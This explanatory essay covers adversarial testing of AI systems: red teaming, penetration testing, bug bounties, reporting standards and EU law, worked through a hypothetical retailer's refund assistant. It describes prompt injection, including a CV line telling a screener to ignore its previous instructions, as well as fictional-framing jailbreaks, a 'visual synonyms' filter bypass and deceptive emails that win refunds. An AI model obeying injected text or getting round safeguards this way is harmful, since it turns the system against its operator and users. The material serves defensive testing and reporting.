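# Adversarial and penetration testing of AI systems: the evidence a claim needs, and the limits of bug bounties and chaos engineering

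## What penetration tests, red teaming, bug bounties and chaos experiments are

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Security specialists have tested computers and networks this way for decades, and their methods include penetration tests, red teaming and bug bounties. Chaos engineering comes from engineers who worried more about outages than about intruders. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed these names for work on their own products, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment. Someone who reads that a vendor has "penetration-tested" its AI assistant will expect what the term implies for ordinary software, but those expectations only partly apply to an AI system.

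### The kinds of test

The simplest security check is the vulnerability scan. A program identifies the operating systems and applications running on a set of machines, compares them with a database of known flaws, and lists possible weaknesses, such as missing patches or careless settings. A scan is quick, and organisations can repeat it often. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scanners often report flaws that do not exist and miss dangers that arise only when several small flaws combine.

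A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt by people to reach stated attack goals on a stated target, with evidence of each success. The testers, often from an outside firm, first agree written rules of engagement with the owner, which set out what they may attack, how, when, and when they must stop. They then look for ways in, try them, and use any access they gain to look for more. According to NIST, a penetration tester exploits a flaw to confirm it, whereas a scanner only checks whether it might exist. The final report describes the flaws, rates the risk and advises on repairs. Because the work needs experts and can crash a live system, NIST thought that a yearly test might be enough, with cheaper scans in between.

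Official definitions of penetration testing differ on how much the testers know. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* lists seven definitions; one gives testers the design documents and source code, while another has them mimic real attackers, using the same tools. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* allows a test to target "some, or all" of a system's security. Two honest penetration tests of the same system can therefore differ a good deal. Much of the difference comes from the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. A tester who starts with only a network address plays an outsider, while one who also has a staff login plays a disloyal employee.

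Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play an adversary. According to CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University), the name became popular through Cold War military simulations in which a red "enemy" team faced a blue home team. In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation as a real adversary might. Under NIST's definition of *red team*, it should also demonstrate what works for the defenders in an operational environment. Penetration testers sometimes look at the defenders' reactions too, so penetration testing and red teaming overlap.

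AI developers use the term "red teaming" more loosely, often to mean that testers type prompts into a model to draw out harmful or unwanted behaviour. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models this way at the hacker conference DEF CON. The challenges included getting a model to give a confident wrong answer to a mathematics problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. This kind of exercise produces a collection of prompts and the models' outputs.

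Benchmark evaluation resembles red teaming, and people confuse the two. In a benchmark evaluation, a developer or researcher runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by a fixed rule to compare it with other models. The tasks may be attacks, such as a thousand known trick prompts, but nobody rewrites them after seeing how the model responds. After a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and companies, CSET reported that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

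A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of defined kinds of flaw. CISA (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes how this works for federal agencies. The agency chooses the systems and funds a pool of money, and researchers submit reports and earn more for more severe flaws. The paid testing ends when the money runs out or the period is over. In the pilot, Hack DHS, more than 500 researchers searched Department of Homeland Security systems in three phases between December 2021 and February 2023. One of them found a flaw that could have let attackers send mail from official department addresses. CISA credits the researchers with finding flaws that traditional testing had missed, but it is promoting its own platform and gives no total, so the case is an example of what a bounty can find, not a measure of how well bounties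 work. The definition in NIST's *bug bounty* entry covers software errors that might allow exploitation. An owner who opens a bounty on an AI system also has to decide which model outputs count as bugs.

Chaos engineering means introducing faults on purpose to learn whether a running system keeps working acceptably. The engineers who run a service do the testing themselves, preferably on the live system, and nobody plays an attacker. They predict that the system's steady state, some measurable normal behaviour, will survive the fault, and then they look for a difference. They come away with either more confidence in the system or a weakness to repair. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice at Netflix, where the main measure was the number of video streams that customers started each second. A program named Chaos Monkey ran continuously during working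 hours on weekdays, so that engineers could respond quickly if a service failed. It picked live virtual servers at random and shut them down. A larger exercise, held once a month, simulated the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region. The faults in *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the standard statement of the method, are crashed servers, malformed responses, spikes in traffic and the like, and do not include dishonest behaviour by customers.

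| Test | Question it answers | Who acts, and on what | For how long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does this system show any known flaw? | A program, on machines and applications | One automated run, at regular intervals | A list of possible flaws, with false alarms |
| Penetration test | Can this attacker reach this goal? | Authorised experts, on a stated target | A fixed period, perhaps once a year | Evidence of each successful attack, and advice on repairs |
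| Red teaming | What could an adversary bring about here? | People or programs in the adversary's role, on an organisation, a system or a model | One exercise, as long as its organiser chooses | Demonstrated attacks; for AI, often prompts and unwanted outputs |
| Benchmark evaluation | How does this model score on these tasks? | A developer or researcher, on a model | One run of a fixed task set | A score |
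| Bug bounty | What can outsiders find? | Paid volunteers, on the systems in scope | Until the money or the period runs out, or indefinitely | Reports of flaws, ranked by severity |
| Chaos experiment | Does the service survive this fault? | The service's own engineers, usually on the live system | From a single trial to continuous automated runs | More confidence, or a weakness to repair |

### The example system: a retailer's support assistant

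Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant that reads customers' emails and order records and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. An attacker wants a refund the retailer does not owe.

A language model, which the retailer probably rents from a developer, writes the replies. The retailer supplies written instructions that cover the refund policy, the tone to take and the requests to turn down. When an email arrives, ordinary software retrieves it and the customer's order record, then joins them with the instructions into one long text. An input filter checks the incoming material for signs of an attack before the model processes it, and an output filter checks what the model produces. If that output contains a request for a refund, the refund tool, also ordinary software, pays the money. All of this runs on the hosting, meaning the servers, databases, staff accounts and the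 keys to the payment system.

Each kind of test covers different parts of the system. A vulnerability scan would examine the hosting and the conventional software, but not whether a clever email can win a refund. A benchmark evaluation would cover the model, quite possibly before the retailer had seen it. Penetration testers trying to get an undeserved refund could attack any part that their rules allow. In a chaos experiment, the retailer's engineers might switch off the input filter and watch whether refunds stop or go out unchecked. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for its digital services, calls for a scope that covers the whole system and not just the software, which for the retailer would include the clerk who approves refunds above $200.

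### Why AI systems strain the borrowed terms

An attack that works on ordinary software will usually work again under the same conditions, unless the flaw depends on split-second timing. Attacks on language models are less repeatable. The model assigns probabilities to possible next word fragments, and the surrounding software commonly picks at random among the likely ones. The same fraudulent email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so a tester who sends it once and records a failure has learned little. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises security teams to design tests that capture this variation, for instance by randomised testing.

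A deeper difficulty is that language models receive both data and instructions as natural language. Conventional software has a related problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat whatever arrives in that field as data. A language model receives data and instructions in a single stream of text, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the technology does not inherently distinguish between the two.

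Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content an AI system reads, turning the system against its user or operator. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The employer's screening system may act on the line instead of treating it as part of the document. Developers try to detect such lines, to mark data as data, or to train models to give real instructions priority. The NCSC regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The NCSC would rather have engineers think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy",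 a system that an outsider can manipulate into using its powers for the outsider's benefit. The retailer's assistant fits that description closely because it can spend $200 at a time and anyone can write to it.

A user jailbreaks a model by giving it input that makes it do something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a chatbot refuses to write a racist speech, so the user asks for a scene from a play in which the villain gives one, and the chatbot writes it. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas the attacker in prompt injection is whoever wrote the material that the system takes in. Prompt injection matters more for the retailer because the thief's words reach the model inside an email.

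Neither attack requires breaking into a server or stealing an account. If a hidden line in an email gets the assistant to issue a refund, the assistant has used permissions that the retailer gave it, the refund tool has worked as its programmers intended, and the login records look normal. Testers who define success as access to a machine would not count this as a penetration, so the retailer has to define success as getting an undeserved refund. Some harms involve no loss to the owner. Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional red teams focus mainly on damage to organisations, while a chatbot can also harm the person talking to it, such as by damaging their mental health.

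AI systems are also usually harder to repair. A conventional flaw is often one isolated mistake that a small code change removes. Engineers generally cannot find the place in a model that let a bad email through, and a fix that blocks one wording may not block its paraphrases. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that an image classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues also concede that nobody can fully patch some conventional flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The difference is one of degree, but it affects how useful a finding is, because the owner of an AI system may fix the reported prompt and remain open to the attack.

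### The dispute over "AI red teaming"

Specialists disagree about whether prompting a model counts as red teaming. CSET's account of the DEF CON event cites experts who consider it closer to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits to see where it fails. A red team in the older sense emulates a real attack on a system, while a prompting contest may involve no hacking. Prompting also leaves out AI systems that do not work in language. CSET also worries that prompting favours safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors), and so neglects theft of the model or the data it can access.

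Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a domain-specific form of cyber red teaming, mainly because most AI systems are models wrapped in layers of conventional software, and attackers target the weakest part, whichever layer it is in. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. In every AI paper the team exploited an AI component, but none of those papers reported the scanning or vulnerability analysis that a cyber team does first. None of the cyber papers had a team exploit an AI component. The review covers only published papers, and companies publish little about their testing, so their internal practice may be better or worse.

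Others want to keep AI and cyber security separate. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes, and that cyber security procedures would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues report this view but reject it. Practitioners also disagree about whether red teaming requires an adversary. Some of the practitioners CSET mentions say it need not involve adversarial methods, because the term has come to cover safety tests in which nobody emulates an attacker.

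The two main camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Sinha and colleagues propose how people should do AI red teaming. They complain that testers now focus on the model and forget realistic attackers, and those who call AI red teaming stress testing make nearly the same complaint. A test that uses only prompts can be either a stress test or adversary emulation. A tester who coaxes the retailer's model into rudeness in a chat window, with no particular attacker in mind, is doing something like a stress test. A tester who emails the support address as a dishonest customer would, with only a customer's access, and keeps revising the email until $200 arrives is emulating an adversary in the full security sense.

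## Writing a testing claim that evidence can confirm or refute

A vendor's claim that "we red-teamed our AI assistant" is hard to refute, because people use the term so loosely that the claim is true if one employee once tried to trick the assistant. A checkable claim includes details that a sceptic could look up and find wrong, such as which version the testers attacked and how many of their attacks worked. The vendor has to settle some details before the test starts, including what counts as a successful attack, because it is easy to pick a convenient definition once the results are in.

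### The parts of a checkable claim

The retailer should start with the decision the test will inform. Suppose it must decide whether the support assistant may keep issuing refunds without approval, and the head of customer service will make that decision. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, explains why it helps to write down both the decision and who will make it. Testing a vendor's safety claim requires different testers, access and standards of evidence from searching for unfamiliar failures. If nobody is responsible for the decision, the test can produce an impressive report that nobody has to act on.

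The claim must also identify the exact version and configuration tested, including the model version, instructions, filters, tools, any memory of earlier conversations, and the settings that control randomness. The retailer can change the assistant's behavior by editing its instructions or replacing a filter, and the developer that rents out the model can update it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that a test of a model without its safeguards does not represent the safety of the released product. Even a model with safeguards may, before release, lack the monitoring and enforcement that surround the public version. If a supplier keeps a component secret, the retailer should list that as a limitation and not guess.

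*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses an example from benchmark testing to show that the set-up of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, asking it to choose one right answer from a list. o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, later tested both models on a slightly different set and required them to identify every right answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who knew only that o3 had taken the virology test could not tell whether it had improved on o1.

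The retailer's threat model might describe a dishonest customer who has an email address and one past order, knows nobody on the staff, and can spend two weeks on the attempt. Without such a description, "the assistant resists attack" has no definite meaning. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) covers research papers in which some adversaries could only type prompts, while others could corrupt a model's training data or had enough computing power to search automatically for text strings that defeat its safeguards.

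Success is fairly easy for the retailer to define. An attack succeeds if the refund tool pays money on an order that the written policy makes ineligible, which the retailer can check in the payment log. A test for dangerous or insulting answers is harder, because a judge has to decide each case, and two judges may not mean the same thing by "unsafe". In both cases the retailer should set the criterion before the first attack. Otherwise it may later excuse a successful attack, for example by calling an ineligible $15 refund a goodwill gesture.

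The retailer also needs a threshold for its decision, such as bringing back the clerk after one undeserved refund. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under it, developers should state which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores beforehand. In one invented example, a developer registers in advance with an outside body that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting.

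A reader also needs to know what access the testers had and how much effort they made. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. The claim should also include who chose and paid the testers, because even an outside firm may depend on the developer for money, access and permission to publish.

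The result should include the number of attempts, the number of successes and the number of distinct methods that worked, since nine refunds obtained with one trick call for a different repair than nine obtained with separate tricks. It should also include confidence bounds, which give the range of success rates compatible with the result. The claim should list the flaws that remain open and describe how the retailer checked its repairs. Last, it should name what nobody tested. Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify any significant risk that the testers knowingly left untested, because customers need to see whether the test covered their use of the system.

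### The support assistant's claim, rewritten

Suppose the retailer's website promises that its assistant "has undergone extensive red teaming to keep your money safe". A checkable replacement, with invented details, might read:

> From 3 to 14 August 2026, two testers from an outside firm we paid tried to win refunds that our policy forbids. They attacked a copy of release 4.2 of our support assistant. The copy had the live system's model version, instructions, filters and refund tool, but used invented orders and no real money. Like a dishonest customer, each tester had an email address and one past order, and could not see the instructions or filters. Before they began, we defined a success as any payment by the refund tool on an ineligible order. We also decided that after one success, a clerk would have to approve every refund until we had fixed the cause. In 160 hours, the testers sent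 1,400 emails and won nine refunds by two methods. We have since blocked one method, which also failed when the testers reworded it. The other still works, so a clerk now approves every refund. Nobody tested images, languages other than English, stolen staff accounts or attempts to fool the clerk.

Evidence could refute almost every sentence in the replacement. The payment log might show a tenth refund, the release history might show that the live system had a weaker filter than the copy, or another tester might get the blocked method working with new wording. The replacement is also much less flattering than the original. It covers only customers who write in English and have two weeks to spare, so the retailer could not shorten it to "our assistant is secure" without going beyond its evidence.

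To check even this version, an outside reader needs an evidence record, meaning the facts about the test that the claim is based on. The record should contain the complete history of each attack, because a screenshot of a single bad answer may leave out the earlier messages, the configuration, or fifty failed tries. A large count of attempts can also mislead if many are near-duplicates or nobody defined success. Much of the record overlaps with the rules of engagement, so the retailer can write those parts once.

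| Item in the evidence record | What it should contain | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The choice at stake, who will make it, and what result would change it | A test with no consequences, or a purpose invented afterwards |
| Version and configuration | Model version, instructions, filters, tools, memory, randomness settings and dates | A test of an easier or older system than the one in use |
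| Threat model | The attacker's aim, access, skill and resources | A claim of protection against attackers whom nobody played |
| Success criterion | The rule, the judge, and the date on which someone wrote the rule down | A definition of success chosen to suit the results |
| Access and effort | Who tested, who paid them, what they could see, and their hours, attempts and tools | A brief or badly equipped attempt presented as a determined attack |
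| Attack history | Every message, reply and tool action, including failures and retries | Selected examples and hidden retries |
| Result | Attempts, successes and distinct methods | "Few problems" with no total to compare them with |
| Flaws left unfixed | Open flaws, repairs and the results of retests | The assumption that the owner fixed whatever the testers found |
| What was not tested | Attackers, inputs and components that the testers left alone | Silence read as a pass |

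### What early AI red teams disclosed

Developers' public accounts of their early red teaming contained only some of this. Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched for reports and news stories about red teaming of generative AI and analysed six cases: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's first Claude model, Claude 2, and the DEF CON event. They compared what the testers attacked, which risks they looked for, who took part, what resources they had, and what happened afterwards. They also surveyed 104 research papers, read public comments to NIST, and held a workshop with specialists. The models are now several generations old, so the study describes how the practice began.

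Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks on its first Claude model, while the developers of GPT-4 and Gopher published only some examples. Elsewhere, organisers withheld the specifics as "too sensitive". Organisers did not report complete costs in any of the six cases. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model, and readers often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

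The study also found that some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. This casts doubt on a common reason developers keep instructions vague, which is the hope that testers will explore widely.

From these findings, Feffer and colleagues argue that vague red teaming "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They start from the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws. The definition didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should take part, what resources they needed or what should happen to the findings, so very different exercises could satisfy it. If a company has no duty to report or repair what it finds, the exercise can become a stamp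 of approval. They consider red teaming necessary, though perhaps insufficient, and object to treating it as an answer to every worry about safety.

There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that outsiders could not check most of these claims. The evidence is weaker for the charge that the testing was theatre, which depends partly on what companies did in private. Feffer and colleagues concede that their cases do not represent the whole industry and that developers may do more than they publish.

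As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions for each stage of a test. Before it begins, the organisers should state which version and safeguards they are testing, which flaw they are looking for and why it takes priority, how much risk they would accept, and who will be on the team. During the test, they should ask whether the testers' time, computing power and access match the adversary's. Afterwards, they should settle who may read the findings, why they are withholding any details, who will make the repairs, and how to check that the repairs work. At a minimum, a report should cover the resources used, how well the test met its original goals, the repairs, and any other relevant tests of the same system. Feffer and colleagues present the questions as a starting point and leave for later research whether the questions improve testing.

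### When finding one flaw is enough

Exploratory red teaming can skip many of these requirements, because a single success proves that a flaw exists. If a tester experimenting with the support address gets an undeserved $200, the claim that the assistant cannot be fooled is false, even if the tester had no threat model and wrote down no success criterion.

Unplanned testing also finds problems that nobody would have put in a plan. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases of the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. OpenAI chose these examples from its own programme, so they are weak evidence of how often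 such testing finds problems. But Feffer and colleagues, who are much more critical of red teaming, found that in all six of their cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

An existence proof shows only that an attacker could reach the failure under the conditions of the test, not how often ordinary customers would run into it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* illustrates the difference with a NIST pilot in which 51 red teamers tried to make AI applications give away protected information. NIST said the exercise did not aim to imitate real-world use, and it studied more realistic use in separate field tests. A failed exploratory attack supports even less, since it shows only that the testers who tried it did not find a way in.

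The essay argues that the rules should fix the target, the limits and the standard of evidence, but leave the choice of attack to the testers. This is a persuasive reply to testers who object that detailed rules make an exercise predictable, as long as the instructions do leave the attack open. Feffer and colleagues found that specific instructions can steer testers towards problems the organisers already expect. The retailer could let its testers explore freely for a few days, keeping full logs, and then build the test with a fixed criterion around what they find. OpenAI similarly turns human testers' discoveries into automated tests that it can repeat on later models.

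### Reporting standards since 2024

Several organisations have since published guidance on what a report should contain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers safeguards against misuse of the most advanced models and has five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. It lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. It then argues that the evidence and the plan justify its claim. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The retailer could use the first step by writing "the safeguards must stop a customer from obtaining a refund that our policy forbids".

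STREAM is more detailed, with 28 criteria that McCaslin and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat, the construction and marking of the test, the version and safeguards tested, the results, comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. All the information has to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to piece it together from several documents. The score measures only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can score well if the developer discloses enough for readers to see the flaws.

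Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports and seven by none. The missing items included example questions, full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, and any concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers broke no promise by omitting these items.

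Neither STREAM nor the comparison settles how to report red teaming. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues say it is not sufficient for red-team exercises, although many of its criteria should carry over. An organisation reporting an adversarial test has to combine STREAM with something like Feffer and colleagues' questions about the adversary's resources and the repairs.

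Canada's guidance is broader and applies to developers, governments and independent evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by the AAIMES Network, a network of public AI institutes. Evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. If a program graded the outputs, they should also explain how far people checked its grading. A program that counts refusals, for instance, may misclassify answers in a way that biases the result.

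Written guidance has not yet produced consistent reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models, and finds systematic gaps in what developers and researchers report. Those results come from benchmarks, which are easier to report well than open-ended attacks.

### Withholding dangerous details

The evidence record for a successful attack contains instructions for repeating it. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, says that publication lets outsiders hold a company to account but may also give attackers a blueprint. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold from the public any detail of a jailbreak test that could help someone misuse the system. If the retailer published the nine emails that won refunds, customers could copy them, and a thief could reword the ones that no longer work.

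Secrecy also carries risks, because a company that may withhold whatever it calls sensitive can hide embarrassing results too. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Much of the record can be published with little risk anyway. Feffer and colleagues say this about costs, and it is equally true of the dates, the testers' hours, the number of attempts and successes, and the list of things nobody tested.

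Confidential disclosure to a reviewer solves most of the remaining problem. Under STREAM, a developer may leave a sensitive detail out of its report if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements when they graded the three reports. The AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer or owner, who may need the full attack to repair the system. The retailer could publish its claim without the emails, show them to a reviewer, and send them to the model's developer.

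It could also publish a hash of the log. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer who receives the log months later can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the log since the hash was published. The hash does not show whether the log was complete in the first place.

How much a reader can rely on a reviewer depends on what the reviewer did. "An independent expert has reviewed our testing" is as vague as "we red-teamed it". A useful statement would include the reviewer's name, who paid for the review, and confirmation that the reviewer read the full log, recounted the successes against the original criterion, and repeated some of the attacks. With those details, there is a strong case for withholding the attacks themselves, but a weak case for withholding almost anything else.

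### What EU law asks developers to document

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this testing, but only from developers of the most powerful models. Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires them to evaluate their models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. The same page lists the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as relevant only to these developers.

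Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm CMS, quotes its requirement for a detailed description, "where applicable", of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, which is in force, so the amended text is the source for exact wording.

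None of these passages defines adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(a) gives its purpose but specifies no attacker, minimum effort or criterion of success. Annex XI gives red teaming as an example, but specialists dispute what that term means. *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A developer could therefore report either a short exercise by its own staff or months of attacks by outsiders as adversarial testing. The reference to standardised methods may eventually narrow what counts, but STREAM, the most detailed of the standards above, does not yet cover red teaming.

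The duty in Article 55(1)(a) also concerns the model and falls on its developer. Even if the retailer's supplier has met this duty in full, it may have tested whether the model helps people build weapons but not whether an email can get the support assistant to issue a refund. In CMS's view, a company that connects a model to its own document store becomes responsible for the red teaming needed to catch malicious output. The support assistant reads order records and customers' emails, so on that view the retailer would have to commission its own test.

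## Scoping a penetration test of an AI system

Suppose the retailer asks a security firm for "a penetration test of our customer website". The testers try to log in as other customers, read strangers' orders and take over the server. They fail, and the firm truthfully reports that it found no serious flaws. But the firm did not test the support email address, because the retailer asked only for a test of the website. Anyone with an email account can still write to that address and perhaps talk the assistant into a $200 refund.

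Conversely, a test of the model alone can miss weaknesses elsewhere in the system. The model might resist every deceptive email, but a thief with a stolen key to the payment system could bypass it. Sinha and colleagues point out that components which are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls. For instance, if the refund tool checked every order against the refund policy in ordinary code, a fooled model could do little harm. Testers can find out whether such a check works only if the scope includes both the model and the tool.

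### Counting induced behaviour as penetration

Conventional testers usually succeed by gaining access they should not have, but someone who fools the assistant gains no such access. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) defines penetration in a way that includes this case. Testers have penetrated a system when they show that the attacker in a stated threat model could realistically make the AI behave in a way that defeats an operational objective, which is an outcome or limit that the owner expects the system to maintain even under attack. For the retailer, one objective might be that the refund tool never pays out on an order that is ineligible under the policy. Break-ins still count, because an attacker could also violate the objective by stealing a key.

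The proposal includes a six-step workflow:

1. Write down the operational objectives precisely enough to test. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague.
2. Trace which of the AI's behaviours affect each objective, including what other software and people do with its output.
3. List every place where the attacker in the threat model could influence those behaviours.
4. Decide which behaviours count as failures, and how severe each would be.
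5. Run attack scenarios, and repeat them, because a model's output varies.
6. Report the whole chain, from what the attacker did to the objective that failed.

The paper's worked example is an assistant that sorts security alerts. The attacker cannot access the company's computers but controls some of the text that the assistant reads. Testers first run an alert without the attacker's text to confirm that the assistant rates it as serious. They then add the text and repeat the run many times. The attack succeeds if, for example, the assistant rates the alert too low for a person to look at it. The example is hypothetical and the paper reports no trials, so nobody yet knows whether testers who follow the workflow find more vulnerabilities than those who don't.

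Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort the results of a penetration test of an AI system into five outcomes, partly to stop testers from reporting every bad answer as an attack.

| Outcome | What the testers have shown | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack violates an objective | A customer's deceptive emails win undeserved refunds |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only under particular settings or permissions | The emails work only when the assistant remembers earlier conversations |
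| Behavioural susceptibility | An attacker can steer the AI, but no objective fails | An email gets the assistant to reply in verse, and no money moves |
| Non-security model failure | The AI errs without any feasible attack | The assistant misreads a date and refunds an honest customer |
| No observed penetration | The attacks tried did not work under these conditions | Two weeks of emails win nothing |

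The definition works well for clear cases like these but is harder to apply to errors that would have happened anyway. In the retailer's rewritten claim, the testers won nine refunds with 1,400 emails, a rate of about 0.6%. If the assistant also wrongly pays 0.6% of polite, ordinary requests for ineligible refunds, the deception may have achieved nothing. To show that an attack induced the behaviour, testers have to send ordinary requests as well and compare the two rates. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include a baseline, but they describe a single run, which would almost certainly miss an error this rare. A thief can also profit from a random error by asking repeatedly. The retailer would then need a more accurate assistant or a check in the refund tool, and better detection of deceptive emails would not help.

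Ordinary fraud is also hard to classify. Suppose a customer falsely writes that a parcel never arrived, and the assistant issues a refund. This looks like a penetration because the customer used a feasible route, the AI made the decision, and the retailer lost money it did not owe. However, the lie would have fooled a human clerk just as easily. The retailer can settle the question in how it words its policy. If the policy allows a refund on the customer's word, the order was eligible and no objective failed. The result therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the objectives. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list how to write objectives as an open research problem, along with how much evidence a tester needs when an attack works only some of the time.

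### What NIST's guide contributes

The retailer can still use NIST's 2008 guide, SP 800-115, for the test procedure. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Managers document their approval during planning, before testing starts. Testers return to discovery with what they learn from an attack, and reporting continues throughout. This loop matters for the support assistant because testers learn from its refusals. If the scope allowed only one round of prepared emails, they couldn't use what they learned in further attacks.

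NIST warns that even experienced testers cannot fully remove the risk of damaging a live system. It recommends using skilled testers, planning in detail, logging everything the testers do, working outside busy hours, and testing on duplicates of the live system. The retailer can base its rules of engagement on the guide's template, which NIST (2008) also lists in a bulletin.

The guide predates language models and does not treat a model as the weak point. It sorts most of the flaws that penetration testers exploit into eight categories, such as careless settings, wrong file permissions and unchecked input. Unchecked input comes closest to a deceptive email, but the guide's example is SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. Allahbakhsh and colleagues present their definition as an extension of conventional testing, so the retailer can combine it with NIST's procedure.

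### Outcomes, channels and goals

The retailer needs to protect privacy and reliability as well as money. The assistant reads order records, so it might reveal one customer's address to another, and an attacker might also disable it so that honest customers get no reply. If the testers concentrate on refunds, they can try harder attacks in the time available, but the result won't show that the assistant is private or reliable. Sinha and colleagues advise estimating the value of each asset and the likelihood of an attack on it before the test begins. The retailer might then find that a privacy breach would cost more than many $200 refunds.

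The next step is to map the components and note what an attacker could influence in each. The email is the obvious channel. Customers may also write parts of the order record, such as a delivery note, and the assistant may store notes from earlier conversations. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish direct influence, where the attacker communicates with the AI, from indirect influence, where the attacker leaves material for it to read later. Testing each extra channel takes time, which is a fair reason to leave some out. But if the testers use only emails, they won't learn whether an attacker could get a refund through a delivery note.

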